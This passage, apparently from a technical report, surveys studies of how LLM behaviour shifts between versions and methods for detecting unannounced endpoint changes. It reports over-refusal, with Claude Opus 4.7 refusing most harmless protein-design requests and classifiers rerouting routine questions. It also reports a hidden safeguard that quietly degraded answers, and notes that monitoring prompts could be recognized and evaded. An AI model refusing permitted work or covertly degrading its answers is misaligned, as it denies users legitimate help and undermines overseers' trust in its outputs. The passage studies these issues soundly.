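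On the balanced test, however, the March version scored 84.0%. Narayanan and Kapoor had found that it called nearly every number prime, which should have produced a score of about 50%. The balanced test resolved the dispute about the June version but did not explain the March version's score.

#### Which composites each side used

Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from all those between 1,000 and 20,000. Narayanan and Kapoor instead multiplied pairs of primes and left out every number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not use a shortcut such as checking the last digit.

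This difference probably explains most of the remaining disagreement, although neither team reported this and it is an inference from their published designs. Of the 16,907 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, only 906 (about 5%) have no factor below 30, so the critics would have rejected all but about 27 of the authors' 500 composites. The last digit is enough to show that 11,401 of the 16,907 (67%) are composite, because it is even or a 5.

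A hypothetical model that checks only the last digit would label a number "composite" if it is even or ends in 5, and "prime" otherwise. On the paper's test, it would get all 500 primes right and about 337 of the 500 composites, for a score of 83.7%. The March version scored 84.0%. On the critics' composites, the last-digit model would answer "prime" every time and always be wrong, which is close to what the critics observed.

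The split between primes and composites fits too. If the March version again recognized 488 of the 500 primes, as in the first draft, it must have recognized 352 composites, or 70%, to reach 84.0% overall. The last digit alone is enough to identify 67% of the composites. A model that also tested correctly for divisibility by 3 would have recognized about 82%.

The transcripts that Chen and colleagues printed look much the same. The March version correctly rejected 16450 as prime because it is even and 9175 because it is divisible by 5. It then divided 4323 by 3 to get 1441 and by 11 to get 393. Both divisions are exact, but it said that each left a remainder and concluded that 4323 was prime. When the researchers asked about 19997 a second time, the model wrote a long list of divisions for 1997 instead and still declared the number prime.

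Other answering patterns could also produce a score of 84%, so the close match does not prove the last-digit explanation. The authors published all the answers, so anyone can test it. If it is right, the March version's accuracy should be nearly perfect on composites that end in an even digit or a 5, and very low on the rest.

If so, both sides were partly right. The critics were right that the March version could not really test whether a number is prime. But calling the two versions "equally bad" overstates the case, because the March version could tell 16450 from 17077, while the June version called nearly everything composite.

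### Answers without working

The June version also did not follow the instruction to think step by step. On the prime number questions, the average answer shrank from 638.3 characters in March to 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]". Chen and colleagues repeated the test without the instruction to measure its effect. The March version's accuracy dropped from 84.0% to 59.6%, while the June version's barely changed, from 51.1% to 51.0%.

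Narayanan and Kapoor also found the steps missing but thought this made little difference, because they considered the March version's steps to be only for show. That reading is reasonable for the prime numbers but harder to apply to the happy numbers, which the revised paper added.

A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Each question asked how many happy numbers were in a short range, and the correct answer was never more than 4.

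The March version was right 83.6% of the time when told to work step by step, and 27.0% when not. Roughly one number in seven is happy and the ranges varied, so no fixed guess would be right close to 84% of the time. The written steps must therefore have helped the model reach correct answers on this task. The June version usually answered "one" and scored 35.2% with the instruction and 32.0% without it. Its answers averaged 10 characters, compared with more than 2,000 for the March version.

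The happy-number results are therefore better evidence of a harmful change than the prime-number results, though they received much less attention. A user whose prompt worked in March would have got much worse answers from it in June. But the paper reports no attempt to get the steps back by rewording the prompt, so it doesn't show that the June version had lost the capability.

### Code that was correct but did not run

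For the programming task, Chen and colleagues took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that tests submitted programs automatically. They chose problems whose public solutions dated from December 2022 or later, so that the models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. The prompt asked for only the code, and the researchers submitted each answer exactly as the model wrote it. Of GPT-4's 50 answers, 26 passed in March and 5 in June.

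Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first draft had not checked whether the code was correct. The June version had started putting formatting marks (three backticks) before and after its programs. In a chat window these marks make code easier to read, but a computer that tries to run the whole answer treats them as an error. The revised paper therefore gives the results with and without the additional text:

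| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answer as given | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, answer as given | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, extra text removed | 46% | 48% |

In June, 35 of GPT-4's 50 answers contained a correct program, up from 26 for the earlier version, but 30 of the 35 failed because of the text around the program. GPT-4 had become much worse at giving answers that run, though it had apparently become better at writing correct programs. That improvement is uncertain, because the rise gives an unpaired z of only about 1.8. A paired test would need the number of problems that each version alone solved, which the paper doesn't report.

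Which measure matters depends on the user. Someone reading the answer in ChatGPT would, if anything, have been better off in June. But if a company's software ran GPT-4's answers directly, switching from the March snapshot to the June one would have broken it until the company added a line of code to strip the marks.

The researchers suspected that many of these changes occurred because GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. They tested this directly, but some of the results have the same problem of strict scoring. When told to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, but the June version did use the brackets and failed because it capitalized the word inside them. Other results are harder to dismiss. When asked not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", GPT-4 complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. It also got worse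 at following two instructions at once, dropping 24 points when asked to remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word.

On the multi-hop questions, however, the June version was apparently much better at keeping to LangChain's format. It is safer to say that GPT-4 changed how it formatted and explained its answers, which broke some prompts and fixed others, than that it became generally worse at following instructions.

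### What the comparison located

The study placed these changes in the roughly three months between the two snapshots. It could not date them more precisely because OpenAI offered no snapshot from in between.

*ChatLog* (2023) instead gave ChatGPT the same tests every month and found two abrupt changes, one between March and April and one between June and July. ChatGPT's score on a reading-comprehension test, for example, fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Regular testing dates changes in the product more narrowly, but it doesn't show when the model's weights changed.

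Neither approach could identify the training change responsible. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia, suggested in Scientific American that OpenAI had accidentally made GPT-4 terser about prime numbers while trying to make it less likely to give offensive or dangerous answers. Her explanation fits the rise in refusals, and Kapoor's idea about the mix of primes and composites fits the new default answer. Both could be true, but outsiders could not test either. OpenAI conceded on July 20 that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most of its metrics had improved, but did not say which tasks.

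Willison (2023), a programmer who doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all, argued that the lack of release notes might be the most important issue, because nobody can build dependable software on a platform that changes every few months without documentation.

### Medical disclaimers in three versions of GPT-4o

Later comparisons have often used more than two versions. One of these, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025), examined whether models warn users that they are not doctors. The researchers showed each model 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?", and asked it 500 medical questions in text. They gave each model every item three times, at the default temperature, between February and April 2025.

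GPT-4o's May 2024 version included a disclaimer in 11.7% of its answers about mammograms, the August version in 1.7%, and the November version in none. Most of the drop therefore came between May and August. Even with the three repeats counted as one answer, the difference between May and August has a z-score of about 6.

An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if the model explicitly said that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count, so the August version may have given that advice just as often as the May version.

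The study's headline figure is weaker evidence. The share of answers to the text questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, but the only model from 2022 was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and later years mix several companies' models. Those models differed widely. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. Comparing the three versions of GPT-4o shows more clearly how a company changed one product. Even there, Sharma and colleagues could not link the decline to a particular update or safety policy, because the companies don't publish how these features work.

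### Election answers, day by day

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o also appears in a much larger study. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions about the election almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They spent $33,482, on top of free credits from OpenAI and Google.

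The researchers had too many answers to read, so they used a small language model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. For each question, the researchers measured how far each day's answer was from the average answer over the whole period. A lasting change in a model's answers appears as a step in the graph of these distances over time.

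GPT-4o's graph has a step on October 2. The researchers had called the model by its alias, which OpenAI moved from gpt-4o-2024-05-13 to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between October 2 and 3. None of the other models changed that day. The snapshot names show that OpenAI had made the new version by early August, and the step shows that programs using the alias got it eight weeks later.

Cen and colleagues could not explain another step, on September 3. It appeared in several GPT and Claude models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had pinned to its June 2024 snapshot. Two competitors are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, so the cause may well have been in the researchers' own software. They mention in a footnote that they switched to a different Perplexity model on September 3, which suggests that they were editing their setup that day. The search-connected version of GPT-4o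 ran through other software and did not show the step. This explanation is an inference, and the results for Gemini 1.0 Pro are evidence against it, because that model ran through the same software as the affected models and did not show the step either.

It is also hard to tell from a step of this kind whether the change matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict what share of the men's and women's vote each candidate would receive both before and after September 3, but after that date it typically began with an apology. Embeddings can find a change among millions of answers, but someone has to read a sample to learn what changed.

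### Refusals in three versions of Claude Opus

The clearest before-and-after result among these studies concerns refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 the same 141 requests for help designing proteins, five times each, with the same one-line system prompt. The requests came in groups of three that described the same task for different targets: a harmless human protein, a target from a dangerous microbe, and either a toxin or a target from one of the most tightly controlled organisms.

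Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the harmless requests, Opus 4.6 refused 33.3%, and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. All three versions refused every request in the most dangerous group, so Opus 4.7's additional refusals made it almost no safer on this test and blocked a lot of legitimate research.

The comparison between the two older versions gives a rough baseline for how much answers vary by chance. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed on only six of 703 matched pairs of answers, three in each direction. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 112 answers changed from help to refusal and one changed the other way. Those 112 answers came from a small number of requests, so they are not independent. Taking the majority of the five answers to each request, Weidener and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 newly refused 23 requests and newly accepted none. McNemar's test on those 23 gives a z of 4.8, still far beyond chance.

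The change came with Opus 4.7, but it may not be in the model's weights. The judges recorded a safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals. On a separate set of 15 openly harmful requests, every refusal by a Claude model came from a content filter, not from the model's own text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a different model, refused 32.3% of the harmless requests, almost the same share as the two older Opus versions. That would be a strange coincidence if each model had learned separately when to refuse. The paper advises reading its results as a measurement of everything between the user and the answer, including filters.

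*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer models in two rounds and found the opposite trend, with the newer GPT and Claude models refusing substantially less often. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different versions with different requests. How often Opus 4.7 refuses protein design requests is weak evidence of how often it refuses other requests.

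### A dip between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored how evenly models treat paired requests from opposite political sides, averaging consistency in tone and in helpfulness. GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.1 52.1%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%. A tester who compared only GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 would have found a drop of 7.5 points and missed the larger drop to GPT-5.2. Most of the change was in the consistency of helpfulness, which fell from 86.8% with GPT-5 to 50.8% with GPT-5.2, then rose to 76.3% with GPT-5.5.

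## Checking whether a version name still serves the same model

These comparisons all rely on the provider's promise that a snapshot will not change. A separate check on the model would have helped Cen and colleagues explain the sudden change in their results for a pinned version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A tester who uses an alias needs to know which day the provider pointed it to a different snapshot.

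In both cases the tester wants to know whether an endpoint (one model name at one provider) still gives the answers it used to. Identical requests often get different answers even when nothing has changed, so sending the same request twice and comparing the answers won't settle this.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The same model can answer the same prompt differently because of random sampling, which a temperature of zero should remove. In practice, answers still vary at temperature zero because computers round numbers, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0043,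 which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again.

A language model performs billions of additions for each token, and their order depends partly on how busy the server is. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the software divides up the arithmetic differently for batches of different sizes. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

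Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified this as the main cause. The lab pointed out that a graphics processor (GPU) repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result, which counts against an older explanation that the GPU's many parts finish their work in an unpredictable order. A post of the same title on OpenAI's developer forum summarizes the lab's test on a real model, in which one prompt sent 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. When the lab used software that does its sums the same way for every batch size, the prompt produced only one answer. Willison (2025) quotes the lab as saying that servers with other kinds of chip have the same problem.

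The hardware a model runs on can also change its results. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature zero in 12 setups, which combined two kinds of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. In BF16, a 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems varied between setups with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. That variation disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds much more finely. The two models that don't reason before answering varied by less than 2 points even in BF16.

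The rounding errors are tiny, so they usually change the answer only where two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one setup, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The two answers differed from that token onward. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a similar pattern in thousands of requests to OpenAI's API with fixed random seeds, which should make each random draw repeat exactly. The outputs rarely differed, and the differences were mostly at a small number of positions in the text.

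A tester therefore has to check whether an endpoint's answers under the same version name now differ from its earlier ones by more than the noise floor, the amount they usually vary.

### Comparing samples of whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed a method that needs only the text of the answers. The tester collects one sample of answers as a reference and a second sample later, using the same prompts and settings. In the paper's main tests, the prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, and the model continued each one for up to 50 tokens. An average of ten answers per prompt was enough.

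The tester then measures how alike the answers are. For any two answers to the same prompt, the method counts the positions at which both have the same token. It averages this count over pairs from the reference sample, pairs from the later sample, and pairs with one answer from each. Suppose these averages are 9, 10 and 7 matching positions. The distance between the samples is

9 + 10 − 2 × 7 = 5.

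If the endpoint had not changed, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy.

To find out whether a distance of 5 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates the distance after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the endpoint has changed.

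Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They quantized some, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save money, and watermarked others, which means adjusting the choice of words so that software can later recognize the text. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected about three in four of these changes. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic.

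The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training was unrelated to the test prompts. Training Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code measurably changed how it continued Wikipedia articles. This helps outsiders, who rarely know what a company was trying to change.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run the originals as the reference. They found that 11 of the 31 endpoints gave different answers from the originals. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

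Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run this check on a GPT or Claude model, because the weights are secret. A tester can only compare an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones, or a reseller's answers with those of the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared one unofficial reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" with OpenAI's and found that they gave different answers. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify an endpoint, since the test covers only the tester's prompts.

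### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a check using these log probabilities is far cheaper.

The tester sends a very short prompt, such as the letter "x", and asks for one token of output. The API returns that token and a list of the most likely candidates, usually 5 to 20, with their log probabilities. The log probabilities vary slightly between requests for the reasons above, so the tester sends the prompt several times on each date and averages the results. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the tester gives it the lowest value on that list, because its true value cannot be higher.

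The test statistic S is the average gap between the earlier and later averages:

S = (1/n) × Σ |earlier average − later average|,

where the sum runs over all n tokens that appeared. Here is an invented example with three tokens and four requests at each date:

| Next token | Earlier requests | Average | Later requests | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.53 | −0.51 | −0.60, −0.57, −0.61, −0.58 | −0.59 | 0.08 |
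| "I" | −1.40, −1.37, −1.42, −1.37 | −1.39 | −1.22, −1.27, −1.21, −1.26 | −1.24 | 0.15 |
| "Hello" | −2.60, −2.66, −2.58, −2.64 | −2.62 | −2.70, −2.65, −2.72, −2.69 | −2.69 | 0.07 |

S is (0.08 + 0.15 + 0.07) / 3 = 0.10. To see how often chance would produce an S this large, the tester pools the eight requests and divides them into two groups of four in each of the 70 possible ways. Only the real division and the same division with the two groups swapped give an S of 0.10 or more, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%, and the change is significant at the usual 5% threshold. With ten requests at each date there are 184,756 possible divisions, so the tester tries only a random selection of them.

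In this example, the probability of "It" fell from about 60% to 55%. The log probabilities make that fall visible after eight requests. A tester who could see only the text would need roughly 1,800 answers at each date for an 80% chance of detecting it by counting how often the answer began with "It".

### Accuracy and cost

To compare the methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 slightly altered copies of an open model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The smallest changes include one step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. The researchers applied the benchmark to five models with up to 8 billion weights and ran each test 1,000 times on every copy.

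The researchers scored each method by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen test result from an altered model is higher than one from an unaltered model. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. For comparison, they included a simple benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, broadly similar to the 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
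|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. They appear to be based on one answer per prompt each hour, with each test pooling answers from several hours.

Log probability tracking is clearly more accurate than equality testing here. Its lead over the algebra questions is less certain because the two intervals overlap, but the method costs less than a thousandth as much. The low score for equality testing doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' results, since most of the changes in TinyChange are much smaller than the ones they tried. For instance, equality testing reliably detected deleted weights only when about half of them were gone, while log probability tracking detected the change when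 a thousandth were gone.

All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights and changes the model much less at each step. The benchmark may also somewhat overstate how well log probability tracking works. The researchers mixed their prompts with other traffic to imitate batching, but they ran the models on one type of GPU, whereas a commercial service may send successive requests to different hardware.

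### Border inputs

Most APIs don't return log probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, 164 of the 710 that answered (23%) supplied them. In a second paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues got similar sensitivity from text alone by using *border inputs*, prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely.

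At temperature T, the probability of the first of two competing tokens is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

where d is its lead over the second, measured in log probability at temperature 1. Suppose that retraining moves d from 0 to 0.03. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.7%, which a tester would never notice in a few dozen answers. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 95%. If the first token had started with a lead of 1, it would have won practically every time both before and after, and the change would have been invisible. The paper proves a general version of this result. As the temperature approaches zero, small changes become impossible to detect on ordinary prompts and ever easier to detect on border inputs.

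Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding makes them common in practice. Variation in serving also helps, because it resolves a near-tie sometimes one way and sometimes the other.

To find border inputs, the tester sends a large number of one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. A prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same answer all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, so this search finds three-quarters of such prompts. The tester then sends each kept prompt 50 times to record how often each answer occurs.

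After that, each check takes 15 requests, three for each of five border inputs. The tester measures the distance between the new answer frequencies and the recorded ones as half the sum of their absolute differences. If the model used to give two answers to an input equally often and now always gives the same one, the distance is 0.5. But even if the model hasn't changed, three answers to such an input will all agree a quarter of the time, and the distance will average 0.25 by chance. One check on one input is therefore weak evidence, so the tester averages the distances over inputs and, in real monitoring, over several days.

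On an expanded version of TinyChange with nine models, border inputs reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest text-only alternative, equality testing at temperature zero, cost $67 a year, about thirty times as much, and reached 0.88. The $0.14 for log probability tracking covers one request an hour, while the $2.20 for border inputs covers 15, so the two methods cost about the same per request.

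Chauvin and colleagues then searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one on 102 of them (78%). They left out expensive endpoints to save money. An earlier search of 93 endpoints, which included some better-known models, found border inputs for GPT-4o at OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic, but none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock after almost 15,000 requests. The method can therefore work for a model at one provider and fail for the same model at another.

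### How stable endpoints are in practice

The largest set of measurements comes from the log probability study. The researchers checked 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. The table adds up the time they tracked each endpoint, so tracking two endpoints for six months counts as one year.

| Provider | Endpoints | Years tracked | Suspected changes |
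|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in open-weight models, which anyone can download. The original weights never change, but each company that hosts them chooses its own precision, software and hardware. Most of the endpoints in the study served open-weight models, so the raw count exaggerates the contrast. Endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had about 0.3 suspected changes per endpoint per year, while the rest had about 1.1. Two of the 37 are probably duplicates, in which the free and paid endpoints for the same model changed together.

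OpenAI's record is encouraging for anyone who relies on pinning. The researchers detected no change between June and December 2025 in the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, one of OpenAI's 19 endpoints in the study. If OpenAI's endpoints had changed as often as the study's average endpoint, the researchers should have detected about six changes.

But only large changes set off the alarm. It compared each group of 24 readings with the next, and went off only if S was above 1.0 and more than 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The change in the worked example was statistically significant, but its S of 0.10 was far too low to trigger the alarm. The alarm would very likely have missed many of the small alterations in TinyChange too, and the accuracy measured there doesn't apply to the field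 results. OpenAI could have made small changes to any of these endpoints without triggering an alarm.

The estimate of zero is also uncertain. Even if changes occurred independently, finding none in 6.9 years would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.43 large changes per endpoint per year. Azure's two changes in four endpoints are too few to estimate a rate. The one the researchers show was on an endpoint listed as gpt-4o without a date, so Microsoft may have moved an alias to a newer snapshot.

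The researchers also had no confirmed list of changes to check the alarms against, so they could not tell how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many real changes they missed. When they asked about some of the earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

In the border-input study, researchers monitored 53 endpoints, chosen from the earlier set of 93, once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Together AI's public changelog clearly confirmed one of the eight changes they found. On January 29, 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model, much as Google redirected two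 of its stable names.

Eight changes in 23 days works out to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the earlier study. The more sensitive alarm may explain part of the difference, but the second study also covered different endpoints at a different time, and 23 days is too short to give a reliable yearly rate.

### What an alarm can tell the tester

Hourly log probability checks can usually date a large change to within about a day. That may be enough for an alias, since a tester who sees chat-latest change on a Tuesday can look for an announcement and start collecting answers from the new model. If a check flags a change in a snapshot during a comparison, the tester should not treat results from before and after the alarm as coming from the same version.

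The alarm doesn't show what changed, as Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge. New weights, a new system prompt and new hardware can all change the probability of the first token, and the test can't distinguish between them. The edited system prompts behind the Grok incidents of 2025, for example, could have set off the same alarm as retraining. The researchers argue that providers should disclose any change that systematically affects the answers, whatever its cause. That standard is reasonable for a developer whose software has just broken, but it doesn't help someone trying to find out whether a company retrained its model.

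An alarm also doesn't show that users would notice a difference. In one case at Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text. The test can also miss changes that users would notice. For example, a provider could shorten its answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which might not affect the first token. These methods therefore make sense as a cheap first check, with the full set of behavior questions rerun when one of them raises an alarm.

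A provider could hide a change by recognizing the monitoring prompts and returning old results for them. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, because the provider's other answers would no longer match and being caught would do more harm than an unannounced update. Testers can make their prompts harder to recognize by varying them. Providers can also obstruct monitoring without meaning to. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. At GPT-4.1 prices, that would raise the yearly cost of sending one request an hour from 14 cents to about $1.70.

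Reasoning models are a bigger obstacle. Border inputs work only if the tester can see the first token the model produces. The researchers could not use them on two OpenAI open-weight models at Amazon because the API hid the reasoning that came first. GPT-6 Astra is a poor fit for either of the cheaper methods because it restricts settings and log probabilities. For a model like that, outsiders mostly have to compare samples of whole answers, which costs more and misses the smallest changes.

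## Telling retraining from a change of configuration

An alarm or a burst of complaints shows only that the answers changed. To find out whether the company retrained the model or changed its configuration, the tester looks for the signs each kind of change tends to leave, then runs a test that varies one thing at a time.

### The trace each cause leaves

| Cause | Typical trace | Test |
|---|---|---|
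| New weights | Two snapshots answer identical requests differently, day after day | Send both the same requests through the API, with no system prompt |
| System prompt | The app changes abruptly and the API does not | Give one snapshot the old prompt, then the new one |
| Reasoning or sampling settings | Answers come faster, get shorter or vary more | Set the values by hand and repeat the questions |
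| Memory | Some accounts or long chats change, and fresh ones do not | Ask again from a new account with memory off |
| Tools | Answers repeat material from the web | Turn search off |
| Routing | Answers fall into two distinct groups, often by topic | Call each model by name and record which one answered |
| Serving change | One snapshot's answers differ between dates or platforms | Run that snapshot on another company's platform |

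Retraining and configuration changes can leave some of the same traces. Shorter answers, for example, can come from retraining, a line in the system prompt or a lower reasoning setting, so the trace mainly helps the tester decide which test to run first.

Reasoning settings are easy to check if the product lets users change them. After Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code in March 2026, users could raise it again with a command and see whether the old quality came back. Anthropic reported that most users kept the new default even after the company added several notices about the setting.

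Saved logs can reveal a change that nobody was testing for. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analyzed 6,852 of the program's session files, containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ (2026), she found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first and was reasoning less deeply. This fits the causes Anthropic announced, though Anthropic did not confirm all of her claims. A retrained model could have produced the same logs, so she would have needed to repeat some tasks at a fixed effort level to rule out retraining.

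Memory faults may appear only in conversations with a particular history. The Claude Code bug that discarded old reasoning affected only sessions left idle, so a tester who opened a new session for every question would never have triggered it. To catch such a bug, the tester can hold the same long conversation twice, once with a pause. The Claude Code bug probably also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because discarding the reasoning forced the software to reprocess text that it would otherwise have kept in a cache.

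Search tools can change a model's answers even when its developer has changed nothing. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 sometimes gave its surname as "MechaHitler". Willison (2025), in *xAI*, quoted the company's explanation that the model had no surname, searched the web for one and found a viral meme about itself.

#### Routing between models

If a product sends a share r of its requests to a second model, the rate of flattery that users see is

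(1 − r) × rate of the first model + r × rate of the second.

Suppose a chatbot divides questions between two models, and the first flatters in 20% of its answers and the second in 60%. If the company raises the second model's share of questions from 10% to 30%, the chatbot's overall rate of flattery rises from 24% to 32%, although neither model has changed.

Routing became a serious problem for testers when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's safety classifiers sent even routine questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as Silicon Canals reported. Users saw a message when this happened, according to *Behold Mythos!*, but a program that saves only the text of the answers can miss the switch. In one test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%, and the software recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark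 Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis published scores that blended both models' answers, while Vals AI published one set that included the Opus answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Publishing both sets is better for comparing versions, because readers can see how much of a difference comes from the switching.

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that lowered the quality of answers about developing frontier AI without any notice to users. Anthropic disclosed it only in the model's 319-page system card, the safety report published with a release. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company backed down after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A tester who compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on such work could have concluded that training had made the newer model worse at it. Testing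 both models on equally hard tasks from other fields would have made the weakness look suspicious, but would not have proved a hidden limit, because training can also leave a model with uneven skills.

### The crossed test

Companies often change the model and the system prompt in the same update. A *crossed test* separates the two by running the old and new snapshots under both the old and new prompts, with all other settings equal. In an invented example, a tester does this with flawed pieces of work and finds these rates of flattery:

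| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 26% |
| New model | 44% | 52% |

Users of the product went from 20% to 52%, a rise of 32 points. Changing only the model adds 24 points (20% to 44%), and changing only the prompt adds 6 (20% to 26%). The remaining 2 points appear only when the new model runs with the new prompt. Statisticians call this remainder the interaction:

52 − 44 − 26 + 20 = 2.

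Retraining therefore accounts for three-quarters of the rise. The figures are slightly different for a company deciding which change to undo. Restoring only the old model in the new product would remove 26 points, and restoring only the old prompt would remove 8.

With 200 separate pieces of work in each cell, the 24-point effect has a standard error of 4.5 points and is far larger than chance would explain. The prompt's 6-point effect has a standard error of 4.2 and a z of only 1.4, so it is not significant. Averaging the prompt's effects on the two models, 6 and 8 points, gives a more precise estimate of 7 points, with a standard error of 3.3 and a z of 2.1, just past the usual threshold for significance.

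The interaction is much harder to measure. Its standard error is 6.5 points, and the tester would need about 17,000 pieces per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 2 points. Using the same pieces in all four cells should reduce that number, but probably not enough to make the test practical.

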